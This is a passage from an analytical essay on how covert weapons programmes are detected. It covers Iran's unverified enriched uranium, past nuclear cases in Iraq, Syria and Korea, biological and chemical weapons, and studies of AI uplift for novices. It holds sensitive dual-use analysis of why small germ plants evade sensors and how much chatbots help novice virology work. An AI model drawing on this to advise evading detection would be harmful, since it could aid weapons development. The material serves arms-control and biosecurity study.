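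Starting with partly enriched uranium can also remove the need for a conversion plant, which better enrichment machines do not. If the uranium is already in the form of uranium hexafluoride, as Iran Watch assumes Iran's is, the programme has no conversion to do, and Kemp's 2008 detection scheme would have nothing to find. If Iran started from natural uranium, it would need a new or undeclared conversion plant, because the strikes of June 2025 heavily damaged the declared one. Iran Watch expected this to increase the risk of detection.

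Some of the footprint remains whatever material a country starts with. It still has to turn the uranium gas into metal before using it in a weapon. The strikes damaged the facilities at Isfahan that Iran had used or planned to use for this, so it would have to repair or replace them. Iran would also need centrifuges. Iran Watch estimated that nearly 4,000 advanced machines were installed but not running when the strikes began and might be salvageable. The IAEA had also been unable to monitor Iran's centrifuge production since early 2021.

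### Iran's unverified uranium and the Isfahan plant

Iran's 60 per cent uranium, which the IAEA last estimated at 440.9 kg, has therefore already taken a large amount of enrichment work. It would be enough for about 13 weapons by Iran Watch's assumptions, or about ten by the agency's more cautious measure. Enriching all of it to weapon grade would take roughly 1,500 SWU, less than a third of what Habib's plant of 1,000 centrifuges could do in a year.

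In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency told its member states that it still could not verify this material. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026), an Arabic newspaper's account of the report, adds that the agency cannot verify the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Inspectors had lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record they keep through visits, seals and cameras, more than a year earlier. The agency could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use.

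The same report covered the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing on the morning of the planned visit. Seventeen months later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency did not know the plant's "exact location, status for safeguards purposes or whether it contains nuclear material". Diplomats believed it was in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the bombing targets, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location and condition remained unknown. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September.

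The immediate cause is lost access, so this does not prove that small nuclear facilities are impossible to find. While its inspectors still had access, the agency could give the size of the 60 per cent stock to a tenth of a kilogram, even though the stock was just as compact then as it is now. Iran had announced the plant, and one visit would have shown where it was and what it held.

Outsiders have been unable to make up for the lost inspections in Iran because what they need to find is so small. Inspectors have still been able to visit only one declared site, the nuclear power station at Bushehr. If Iran had closed that too, satellites could still have shown whether the reactor was giving off heat, but they can't monitor a few hundred kilograms of uranium this way.

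The plant is a weaker example of how small size makes detection harder. No inspector has seen it, so the agency does not know how large it is. If it is in the tunnels, the rock above it would hide a large plant from satellites almost as well as a small one.

If Iran let inspectors back in, they could settle some of these questions much faster than others. They could find the declared plant in a day if Iran took them to it, and could weigh and sample whatever uranium Iran showed them. If the total fell short of 440.9 kg, they would have to work out whether the bombing had buried or scattered the rest or whether Iran had moved it to an undeclared site. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in the November report that his inspectors were ready to return at short notice, but Iran ruled out a return to regular monitoring under present conditions.

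## How hidden nuclear programmes were found

Nobody outside Iran can account for its enriched uranium, partly because the material is compact and partly because inspectors have lost access. This case alone cannot show how much each cause matters, but six earlier cases in Iraq, Iran, Syria, North Korea and South Korea allow a rough test. They ranged from work on a fraction of a gram of uranium to a programme with tens of thousands of staff.

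### Iraq's calutrons

Iraq's secret programme was the largest of these. Davis and Kay (1992), who had both served as inspectors there, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge had employed fewer than half as many people at its peak. Davis and Kay also estimated that the staff and equipment Iraq committed between 1981 and 1991 were worth $5 billion to $10 billion.

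Outsiders knew very little about Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War. On 16 January 1991, the eve of the allied bombing campaign, the target list contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors later uncovered more than twenty, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists.

Iraq put much of its effort into calutrons. A calutron sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, separating them from the heavier ones. The United States used calutrons to make material for its first atomic bombs, but they were slow and used a great deal of electricity. American analysts therefore discounted the possibility that Iraq would choose them, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a press report from after the Gulf War. Calutrons have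 a much larger footprint than centrifuges, but this is of little help to analysts who are not looking for them.

Iraq had put prototype equipment at Tuwaitha, a research centre where IAEA inspectors regularly checked declared nuclear material. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), inspectors did not normally have access even to buildings next door to the ones they visited. An article in the IAEA's bulletin reported that the press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but that there was no hard information. National intelligence services had little to add.

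The physicist André Gsponer disputes this account. In an article on the Nuclear Weapon Archive website, he wrote that he had inferred Iraq's choice of method as early as 1979. Even if he was right, governments never accepted his inference.

Outsiders learned the truth about Iraq's nuclear programme after the war, from defectors and the analysis of dust. An Iraqi engineer who fled to an allied intelligence service disclosed that much of the programme had survived the bombing, including electromagnetic equipment ready to start enriching uranium. Iraq had used the month before inspections began to remove the most incriminating equipment and invent explanations for the rest.

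The inspectors wiped surfaces and collected soil, plants and water, taking 464 samples of non-nuclear material on their first eight visits. Some contained uranium with far less uranium-235 than the 0.3 per cent or so that commercial enrichment plants left in their waste. Only electromagnetic or laser separation could have produced such uranium. After three inspections, Iraqi officials had to admit to the calutrons.

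Of the six cases, Iraq provides the clearest evidence that access matters separately from size. Inspectors had visited Tuwaitha without noticing the equipment there. In 1991 the equipment was no bigger, and Iraq had just removed much of it, but the UN Security Council now let inspectors look in any building.

Iraq's secrecy also seems surprising under Grimes's leak model. If all 27,000 people had known the secret for ten years, the chance of a leak would have been about 65 per cent at the model's lowest leak rate and close to 100 per cent at its highest. But most of them probably knew only their own part of the work. Defecting was also dangerous while the government was secure, and at least three officials with detailed knowledge fled in the months after its defeat.

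Iraq's programme had produced very little by then. Iraq told inspectors that it had made 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2 per cent and 685 grams enriched to 3 per cent, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. Together these contain about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than 0.3 per cent of the amount the IAEA uses as its measure for one weapon. But Davis and Kay thought Iraq was only 18 to 30 months from having enough for a bomb.

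Even inspectors with exceptional powers took years to learn about some of Iraq's nuclear work. In August 1995, more than four years after the Gulf War, Iraq invited the IAEA to Baghdad to receive information it had withheld. Iraq said a general, Hussein Kamel, had ordered officials to withhold it. The information covered a crash effort that Iraq had begun after invading Kuwait in 1990. Iraq had planned to take uranium from a reactor under safeguards, but Baker found that it gave up after bombing destroyed other equipment it needed.

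Inspectors also followed false leads. On their tenth visit, according to a United Nations document, they searched in detail for an underground plutonium reactor at a site the UN's commission had chosen, but found no sign of one.

### What the IAEA changed

Before 1991, governments generally assumed that a state wanting a bomb would have to divert material from declared sites, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies*. They expected intelligence agencies to notice any separate facilities. The IAEA could already request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but this was an exceptional step and required specific information about where to look.

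In 1993 the agency began a reform effort called Programme 93+2, which centred on environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cloth, seals the cloth in a bag and sends it to a laboratory. Analysts can measure the whole sample at once, which is cheaper but averages everything on the cloth, or they can measure the isotopes in single particles, some only a thousandth of a millimetre across. Measuring particles individually reveals a speck of highly enriched uranium even if ordinary uranium surrounds it.

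Sampling works well inside buildings because people and air currents carry particles into corridors and neighbouring rooms, and washing rarely removes them all. It can also give misleading results. In Iraq, a scientist from an American laboratory apparently caused false readings by leaving particles from home at several sites. One building's concrete contained nearly as much uranium as some ores.

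The Office of Technology Assessment expected sampling to help most at declared sites. For searching a whole country, testing rivers looked more practical than testing the air. In Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency sampled 50 river stations every two years, which gave it a high probability of detecting significant plutonium production.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors access to buildings beside the ones they already inspected. States that accept it must also tell the International Atomic Energy Agency about non-nuclear buildings on nuclear sites, uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. Their rights are narrower elsewhere in the country, where they may take environmental samples but can use other methods only if the samples leave a question open. A state that says it cannot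 provide access there may offer a nearby location instead.

According to Baker, no state is known to have tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while it had an Additional Protocol in force, so he calls the protocol nearly untested. The protocol may have deterred governments, or few may have wanted to try.

### Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor

In 2000 Iran began building two enrichment plants at Natanz, a pilot plant and an underground hall planned for about 50,000 centrifuges. The public did not learn of the site until an Iranian dissident group revealed it in 2002. Some analysts argue, persuasively in Baker's view, that American intelligence had told the IAEA first.

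Smaller parts of Iran's nuclear programme stayed hidden for longer than the large enrichment site at Natanz. Iran imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991 but did not declare it until 2002, according to the World Nuclear Association. Inspectors also found traces of highly enriched uranium at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, where Iran had done enrichment work before moving it to Natanz. Both discoveries followed from questions about Natanz. Investigating a large site can therefore expose small ones that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

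Iran's plant at Fordow, built into a mountain, was much smaller, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, shortly before Western governments announced it. Baker cites a report that Iran disclosed the plant only after learning that Western intelligence had found it. Iran said it had started work there in 2007, which would mean it kept the plant secret for about two years, though others dated the start earlier.

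A running reactor gives off so much heat that it should be easier to find than a centrifuge plant, but Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor in September 2007, before it had started running. American officials said the following April that construction had begun in 2001. They released photographs from inside the building, which a satellite could not have taken.

The IAEA did not know about Syria's reactor until Western intelligence agencies told it after the bombing. Even then, it did not demand a special inspection, and it found against Syria only several years later.

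The IAEA has depended on intelligence tips to find undeclared nuclear facilities. By Baker's account, it had investigated what proved to be such facilities in four states. Its investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely because of tips. In Iraq, it was using the special powers it had received after the war.

### A hall in plain sight and a fraction of a gram

North Korea started working on uranium enrichment in the late 1980s, according to 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021*, and obtained centrifuges from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network in the 1990s. The United States confronted it about the programme in 2002. Outsiders suspected that North Korea was enriching uranium but did not know where.

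In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, and began converting an old fuel factory there. The new hall measured 120 by 15 metres and held about 2,000 centrifuges. In November 2010 North Korea showed it to a visiting team led by Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Satellites had photographed North Korea's enrichment building at Yongbyon during the work. The images showed its new blue roof but not the layout underneath. Analysts had plenty of pictures of Yongbyon, but they were expecting a different kind of place. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010), "We all thought it would be some secret tunnel under a mountain."

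Lewis also described a false alarm. Khan had said that North Korea already had such a plant in 2002, a claim that now appeared to be wrong. Lewis thought Washington's response to that possibility set off the events that ended a 1994 agreement freezing North Korea's plutonium production.

Outsiders know where one of North Korea's uranium enrichment plants is, but its output is still hard to measure. At full capacity it should have needed 300 to 400 transfers of uranium gas cylinders after 2012, and 38 North saw none in its satellite images. But melting snow on the roofs suggested that the plant was heating equipment it needs only when enriching. Outsiders also cannot be sure how many other plants there are. In September 2024 North Korea published photographs of its leader touring one that was probably at Kangsong, a site analysts had suspected since 2018. Estimates of North Korea's highly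 enriched uranium at the start of 2024 range from 300 to 1,700 kg, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

South Korea's activity was the smallest of the six. In August 2004 its government told the IAEA that scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, which no satellite could have detected. South Korea's Additional Protocol had come into force six months earlier, and Baker credits the protocol, which obliged the government to disclose more, with helping to bring the work to light.

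### Were larger programmes found sooner?

The table shows how long each activity lasted before it became public. The times are approximate because they depend on what counts as the start of the work.

| Hidden activity | Size | Time hidden | What exposed it | Who knew earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment effort | 27,000 staff in the whole programme | About 10 years | Defectors and inspections after the 1991 war | Intelligence services had fragments |
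| Natanz, Iran | Pilot plant and a hall for about 50,000 centrifuges | About 2 years | Dissident group, 2002 | Probably US intelligence |
| Fordow, Iran | About 3,000 centrifuges | 2 years or more | Iran's letter to the IAEA, 2009 | Western intelligence |
| Syria's reactor | One reactor, not yet running | About 6 years | Israeli air strike, 2007 | Israeli and US intelligence |
| Yongbyon hall, North Korea | About 2,000 centrifuges | 19 months | North Korea showed it to visitors, 2010 | Programme suspected, location unknown |
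| South Korea's laser experiments | About 0.2 grams of uranium | About 4 years | South Korea's declaration, 2004 | Not publicly known |

These cases do not show that outsiders find larger programmes sooner. Iraq's was the largest by staff and stayed hidden the longest. Natanz was designed to hold more than fifteen times as many centrifuges as Fordow, but both were discovered after about two years.

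They do not disprove the claim either. North Korea and South Korea chose when to reveal their work, so the times in those two rows are weak evidence of how long outsiders would have needed. Of the four remaining cases, which come from three countries, one predates the reforms and the spread of commercial satellite images.

The daily risk of discovery from the previous calculations offers a way to interpret Iraq. That risk, h, was proportional to size S raised to a power a. Written in full,

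h = k × S^a

where k stands for how hard outsiders look and how close they can get. If a is 0.5, a country that attracts a hundredth of the attention and access can run a programme 10,000 times larger at the same daily risk. Nobody can measure k, but Iraq suggests that it was low there before 1991. If the chance of discovery had been 25 per cent a year, the programme would have had only a 6 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

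Smaller programmes are harder to detect only if outsiders look equally hard for small and large ones. Governments watched Iran closely after 2002, which may be why they found Fordow about as quickly as the much larger Natanz.

### The programmes missing from the record

All six programmes came to light, so they are a biased sample, like Grimes's three scandals. There would be about six known cases if outsiders had learned of 90 per cent of seven programmes, or 30 per cent of 20. Studying the six more closely cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

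*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced the Nuclear Latency dataset, the broadest record of secret nuclear plants. It lists 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants that countries started building between 1939 and 2012. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Of the 31 countries that built at least one plant, 21 built at least one in secret.

The researchers coded a plant as covert if the outside world did not know about it when work began. They included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed that it existed, so any that remain secret are missing. They searched only the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, and they left out reactors, so Syria's is not included.

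About 40 per cent of the plants were laboratories, so the total is a poor measure of the number of serious weapons efforts. A later version of the dataset, documented as *nl_1.2_df*, has 253 plants. It records when construction and operation started, but not when or how outsiders discovered each plant, so it cannot be used to test whether they found large plants sooner.

Baker gives two reasons for thinking that few weapons programmes have stayed secret. First, states want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, and both require other countries to know about them. Second, a new government, or an old one whose interests change, may reveal what was hidden. He cites Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya as cases where this happened to some degree.

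The argument about deterrence and prestige is strongest for finished arsenals, though Baker notes that Israel and South Africa, two of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons, were not quick to announce theirs. The argument does not apply to states that are still working towards a bomb or have given up. Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only North Korea went on to obtain them, so the other six had no arsenal to announce.

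Political change can expose a programme whether or not outsiders were able to detect it, which makes it a useful check on detection. Of Baker's five examples, Iraq, Libya and Yugoslavia did secret work while under the older form of comprehensive safeguards, and inspectors missed it in all three countries. Intelligence agencies may have known more, and three cases are very few, but these cases don't support the idea that inspections alone would have caught most programmes before 1991.

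The check works only where there has been a political change, so it is least useful for current programmes in countries whose governments have stayed in power and have no reason to confess. Fuhrmann and Tkach likewise expected any plants missing from their list to be mostly recent ones, built by states already under suspicion.

The IAEA is also cautious about declaring countries free of secret nuclear work. Baker reports that its evaluations for 2021 were still open for 60 of the 132 states with both comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol. The figure was similar before the pandemic. An open evaluation means that the agency has not yet concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, and it is not an accusation.

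## Biological and chemical weapons

An inspector looking for secret nuclear work can follow the uranium, which every such programme has to mine, buy or divert. Biological weapons programmes have nothing equivalent to track. The starting material can be a sample too small to see, and the equipment is much the same as a vaccine maker's. An observer who found the plant and measured it would still know little about how much harm it could do.

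### What a plant's size reveals

Analysts who know an enrichment plant's size can estimate the most weapon material it could make in a year. This method does not work for microbes, because they multiply. Ten doublings increase a population about a thousandfold, so someone who starts with a thousandth of the amount is only ten doublings behind. Inspectors cannot account for living agents the way the IAEA accounts for uranium, because the amount in a freezer today does not limit the amount that could exist next month.

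Contagion further weakens the link between size and harm. If each patient infects two others, an outbreak that starts with 10 cases is only about 3.3 rounds of infection behind one that starts with 100, because 2^3.3 is about 10. Immunity and public health measures would slow both outbreaks.

Chemical weapons are more like nuclear weapons than biological weapons are. The American Prospect (2001) quoted President Clinton calling nuclear and chemical arms "finite", in contrast to germs. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so the harm it can do grows with the quantity, and armies need tonnes of it. Factories that make that much are visible, but they look like the ones that make pesticides and medicines.

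Governments have at least agreed to inspections for chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks declared plants and chemicals under a treaty in force since 1997. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international mission removed. The OPCW later concluded that the Syrian air force had used a nerve agent in 2017. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites were linked to chemical weapons, several times as many as Syria had declared. Measuring tonnage worked for the declared stock but gave little protection against undeclared weapons.

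The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. It bans types and quantities of germs that have no peaceful purpose, but allows research on defences. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) pointed out that the treaty did not define defensive research and provided no means of catching cheaters. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have made countries disclose some defensive work and open the sites to inspectors. Officials feared that the disclosures would show adversaries where the country was most vulnerable. Biotechnology is hard to distinguish from weapons work and is widely used in the civilian economy. The same combination made limits on anti-satellite weapons hard to negotiate.

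### The Pentagon's test plant in Nevada

In the late 1990s, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ plant in a disused recreation hall at the Nevada Test Site. The project was called BACUS, for Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures. A Pentagon spokeswoman said its purpose was to see how easily somebody could obtain the necessary materials commercially, according to the US Department of State's *Defense Department Report, September 4* (2001). The project apparently also aimed to learn whether small plants give off signatures that would identify them, according to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (2001).

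The fullest press account is Lowy's *Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax* (2001), though its headline is wrong, because the team made harmless microbes that stood in for a dangerous one. The team included microbiologists and engineers with experience common in the drug and pesticide industries, but no germ-warfare experts. They bought their equipment from ordinary suppliers, and the project cost about $1.6 million. The laboratory was about 20 feet by 10, according to AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001). That is less than a twentieth of the floor area of Habib's centrifuge plant for one bomb a year.

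The team placed sensors around the building and farther away. They looked for the signs police use to find illegal drug laboratories: purchases, chemicals, sounds, smells and heat. They made one batch in winter 1999 and another in summer 2000 to see whether the season made a difference.

The Pentagon has not published the results. When AlterNet's reporter visited, a spokeswoman for the agency would not disclose whether there had been any signatures. Lowy reported that the plant had no significant signature, citing Craig Smith, an infectious disease specialist whom she did not describe as a member of the project. Jay Davis, the former head of the agency, who had overseen the project, told her that he would have liked it to prove unnecessary, but that it had not.

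A decade later, the *Bio-Response Report Card* (2011) from the WMD Center, a non-profit led by two former US senators, gave a stronger account, in which the study concluded that intelligence agencies would find such a plant extremely difficult, if not impossible, to detect, even with national technical means. It also called the product "weaponized", whereas Davis had told Lowy that the team stopped short of that to avoid breaking the treaty. The accounts agree that detection was poor, but nobody outside government can check how poor it was or which sensors came closest to detecting the plant.

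If these accounts are right, the result counts against remote sensing. The people running the sensors knew which building to watch and could put instruments beside it, which is far easier than searching a country. But the test could not measure the risk that an informant would expose a secret plant, because the staff were doing authorised work and had nothing to report. Miller and colleagues found that the Pentagon had not told the White House about the plant. The public learned of it only in September 2001.

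According to Democracy Now!'s *Exposed*, the press revealed in 2003 that the United States had also built a mobile germ plant to help its forces detect such units. A mobile plant is even harder for outsiders to detect because a satellite image taken last month may show nothing at its current location.

### A superpower, a cult and a set of letters

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then built the largest germ-weapons programme known. Miller and colleagues wrote that it employed tens of thousands of people and took up entire cities. Much of it ran under Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made medicines and vaccines. The programme's size did not reveal it, because a large weapons plant looks much like a large pharmaceutical plant.

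American officials did have suspicions. In 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Outside scientists disagreed about this for more than a decade. When a team was able to visit in the early 1990s, it mapped the victims' movements and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. By then, insiders had told Western governments much more. The director of a Biopreparat institute defected in 1989, and the organisation's deputy head followed in 1992.

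Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult with thousands of members, university-trained scientists and assets that investigators estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. Between 1990 and 1995, it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Neighbours noticed one attempt, in 1993, because of the smell. Local officials asked to inspect the cult's building, but the cult refused and they did not pursue it further. Years later, scientists tested a sample that officials had kept and found a harmless strain used in vaccines.

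The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It released a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. In November, police found a breakdown product of the agent in soil near the cult's compound, and a newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. On 20 March, cult members attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Police raided the compound two days later. In the four-step chain from activity to accepted finding, the plant gave off a signature and analysts recognised it, but the authorities took too long to act on it.

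In autumn 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people. If the official conclusion is right, the attack required no new facility. The FBI first focused on a scientist whom the government later cleared and compensated, then on Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. It closed the case in 2010 and named him as the sole culprit. A National Academies panel found a year later that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from, so the case rests partly on circumstantial evidence that no court has tested.

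| Case | Scale | What outsiders noticed at the time | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet programme | Tens of thousands of staff | An outbreak with a disputed cause, 1979 | Defectors, 1989 and 1992 |
| Aum Shinrikyo | A rich cult with its own scientists | A smell, 1993; chemical traces in soil, 1994 | Police raids after the subway attack, 1995 |
| Anthrax letters | One person with access to an official laboratory, according to the FBI | Nothing before people fell ill | An FBI finding in 2010 that some scientists still question |

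The Soviet programme, the largest of the three, stayed secret longest, as Iraq's did among the nuclear cases. Unlike Iraq, the Soviet Union faced no inspectors, and its cover story was plausible because the organisation running the programme also made medicines.

Any system that relies on noticing victims can also miss failed attacks. Aum's germ attacks failed so completely that no doctor saw anything unusual, which spared Tokyo but left the cult free to try other weapons. Other such failures may have gone unrecorded.

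### Detecting an attack instead of a plant

Because small biological weapons plants are hard to find, governments put much of their effort into recognising an attack quickly. The United States samples the air in about 30 metropolitan areas and at special events through a programme called BioWatch (Moore, Landree and colleagues, 2018, *Environmental Biodetection and Human Biosurveillance Research and Development for National Security*). Other federal systems monitor people for unusual illness. A timely alarm from either can let doctors give preventive drugs to people who have been exposed but are not yet ill.

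BioWatch technicians collect filters and take them to a laboratory, so a result may arrive as much as a day and a half after a release. If people fell ill five days after breathing in an agent, doctors would then have about three and a half days to treat them before the first symptoms. Hospitals have to see several similar cases before anyone suspects an attack, so an alarm from them arrives after some patients are already seriously ill. BioWatch detects only selected agents, and only in the air. Natural relatives of those agents live in soil and animals and can trigger false alarms. By the mid-2010s the filters had produced more than a hundred positive results, none of them from an attack.

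The first anthrax letters of 2001 were postmarked 18 September. Officials announced the first diagnosis, of a man in Florida, 16 days later, on 4 October. A second set of letters was postmarked 9 October, so recognising the first attack did not prevent the next one. Detection at the point of use can only limit the damage after an attack, whereas IAEA inspections aim to catch a diversion of nuclear material before a weapon exists.

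In 2011 the WMD Center graded American readiness for a biological attack. It gave detection and diagnosis a C for small attacks, a D for large ones and an F for large attacks with drug-resistant germs. It gave the ability to trace an attack to its source a D for anthrax and an F for every other agent. The center nevertheless argued that the main defence had to be the ability to respond after an attack, because terrorist groups could now make sophisticated biological weapons and traditional deterrence might not work against them.

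Some of the tools have improved since 2001. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has a test that can identify thousands of different microbes within 24 hours. The government also planned a national centre for bioforensics, the science of tracing germs to their source, as part of a larger biodefence laboratory (Congressional Research Service, 2005). But identifying a microbe does not show who grew it, and tracing may get harder as more firms make products with living cells. IARPA's *B-SAURUS*, a research programme run for the American intelligence agencies, aims to work out how somebody made a biological product without relying on a database of "fingerprints", which may become less useful as manufacturing methods multiply.

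Tracing an attack to its source can also help prevent attacks, if governments that expect to be caught are less likely to attack. A nine-year investigation that pursued a wrong suspect is a weak deterrent, especially against someone who does not expect to survive.

### Is skill the real barrier?

There have been few attacks, which is puzzling if germ plants are so easy to hide. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who points out that most people do not want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely also have deep biological expertise. Aum had money, scientists and several years, but its biological weapons effort still failed. On this view, the scarce input is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down.

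*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) argues that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. The group works at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. It estimates that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, while diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. It thinks some forms of misuse would require only the easier skills. These are the judgements of experienced laboratory scientists, who did not test them on novices.

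A large trial had already tested part of it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI chatbots of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

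Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. Because so few succeeded, the data are consistent with AI having any effect from cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

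Some weaker evidence favoured AI. On a task that involved keeping cells alive, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group took about six days less. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

More than half of the internet group also managed the cell task alone, though the researchers had expected it to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. That result supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills, but the very low success rate for the whole sequence supports those who think skill is still a substantial barrier.

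The trial left out some real obstacles, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. The conditions also favored AI, because the companies' usual filters against dangerous requests were off. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth co-author), a reanalysis of the participants' chat records and notebooks. It concentrated on a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of 60 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at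 the bench was up to 41 per cent, not about 21 per cent (12 of 56). The chatbots' bad advice accounted for part of the failure.

The higher figure is an upper limit, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis still makes the trial weaker evidence that the need for hands-on skill will stop novices. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they expect future trials to show a larger benefit.

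AI already gave novices a large advantage on computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies from 2024 that found little or no benefit, which suggests that the advantage has grown as the models have improved. However, the results of the 153 novices show that a plan does not guarantee success.

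People also do not draw out all the knowledge that models contain. On a test of practical virology questions, experts averaged 22 per cent and novices with AI 28 per cent, while the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Some of the gap between the novices and the models comes from comparing different generations of models. The rest would shrink if models became easier to use, even if their knowledge did not improve.

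The need for expert judgement has been a more durable barrier. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. Single-sentence hints showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it, so this barrier may not last either.

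The companies make a similar distinction. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one, though it acknowledged some uncertainty. In an outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, MCNAIR urged the company to develop new tests, run more tests with human participants and commission independent assessments.

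The skill barrier helps outside observers mainly by forcing a programme to involve more people. In the leak model, a small team's risk of a leak is roughly proportional to its headcount, so an AI system that let two people do the work of ten would cut that risk to about a fifth. It would also leave fewer recruits, former colleagues and teachers who might notice something. However, a novice who depends on a commercial chatbot leaves a record of questions with the company that runs it, and one who orders DNA may have the order screened by the supplier. BACUS left neither kind of trace, because its staff were already trained and chatbots of this kind did not yet exist.

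## AI training and the size of hidden data centres

A site that trains the largest AI models is far bigger than a germ laboratory. In late November 2026, the AI data centre with the most computing power was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research group that maps such sites, estimated that it held the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and could draw 946 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses on average. Nobody could build such a site without outsiders noticing. A government trying to enforce a limit on AI training would worry more about small sites that could still produce a dangerous system.

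### Why training leaves a footprint

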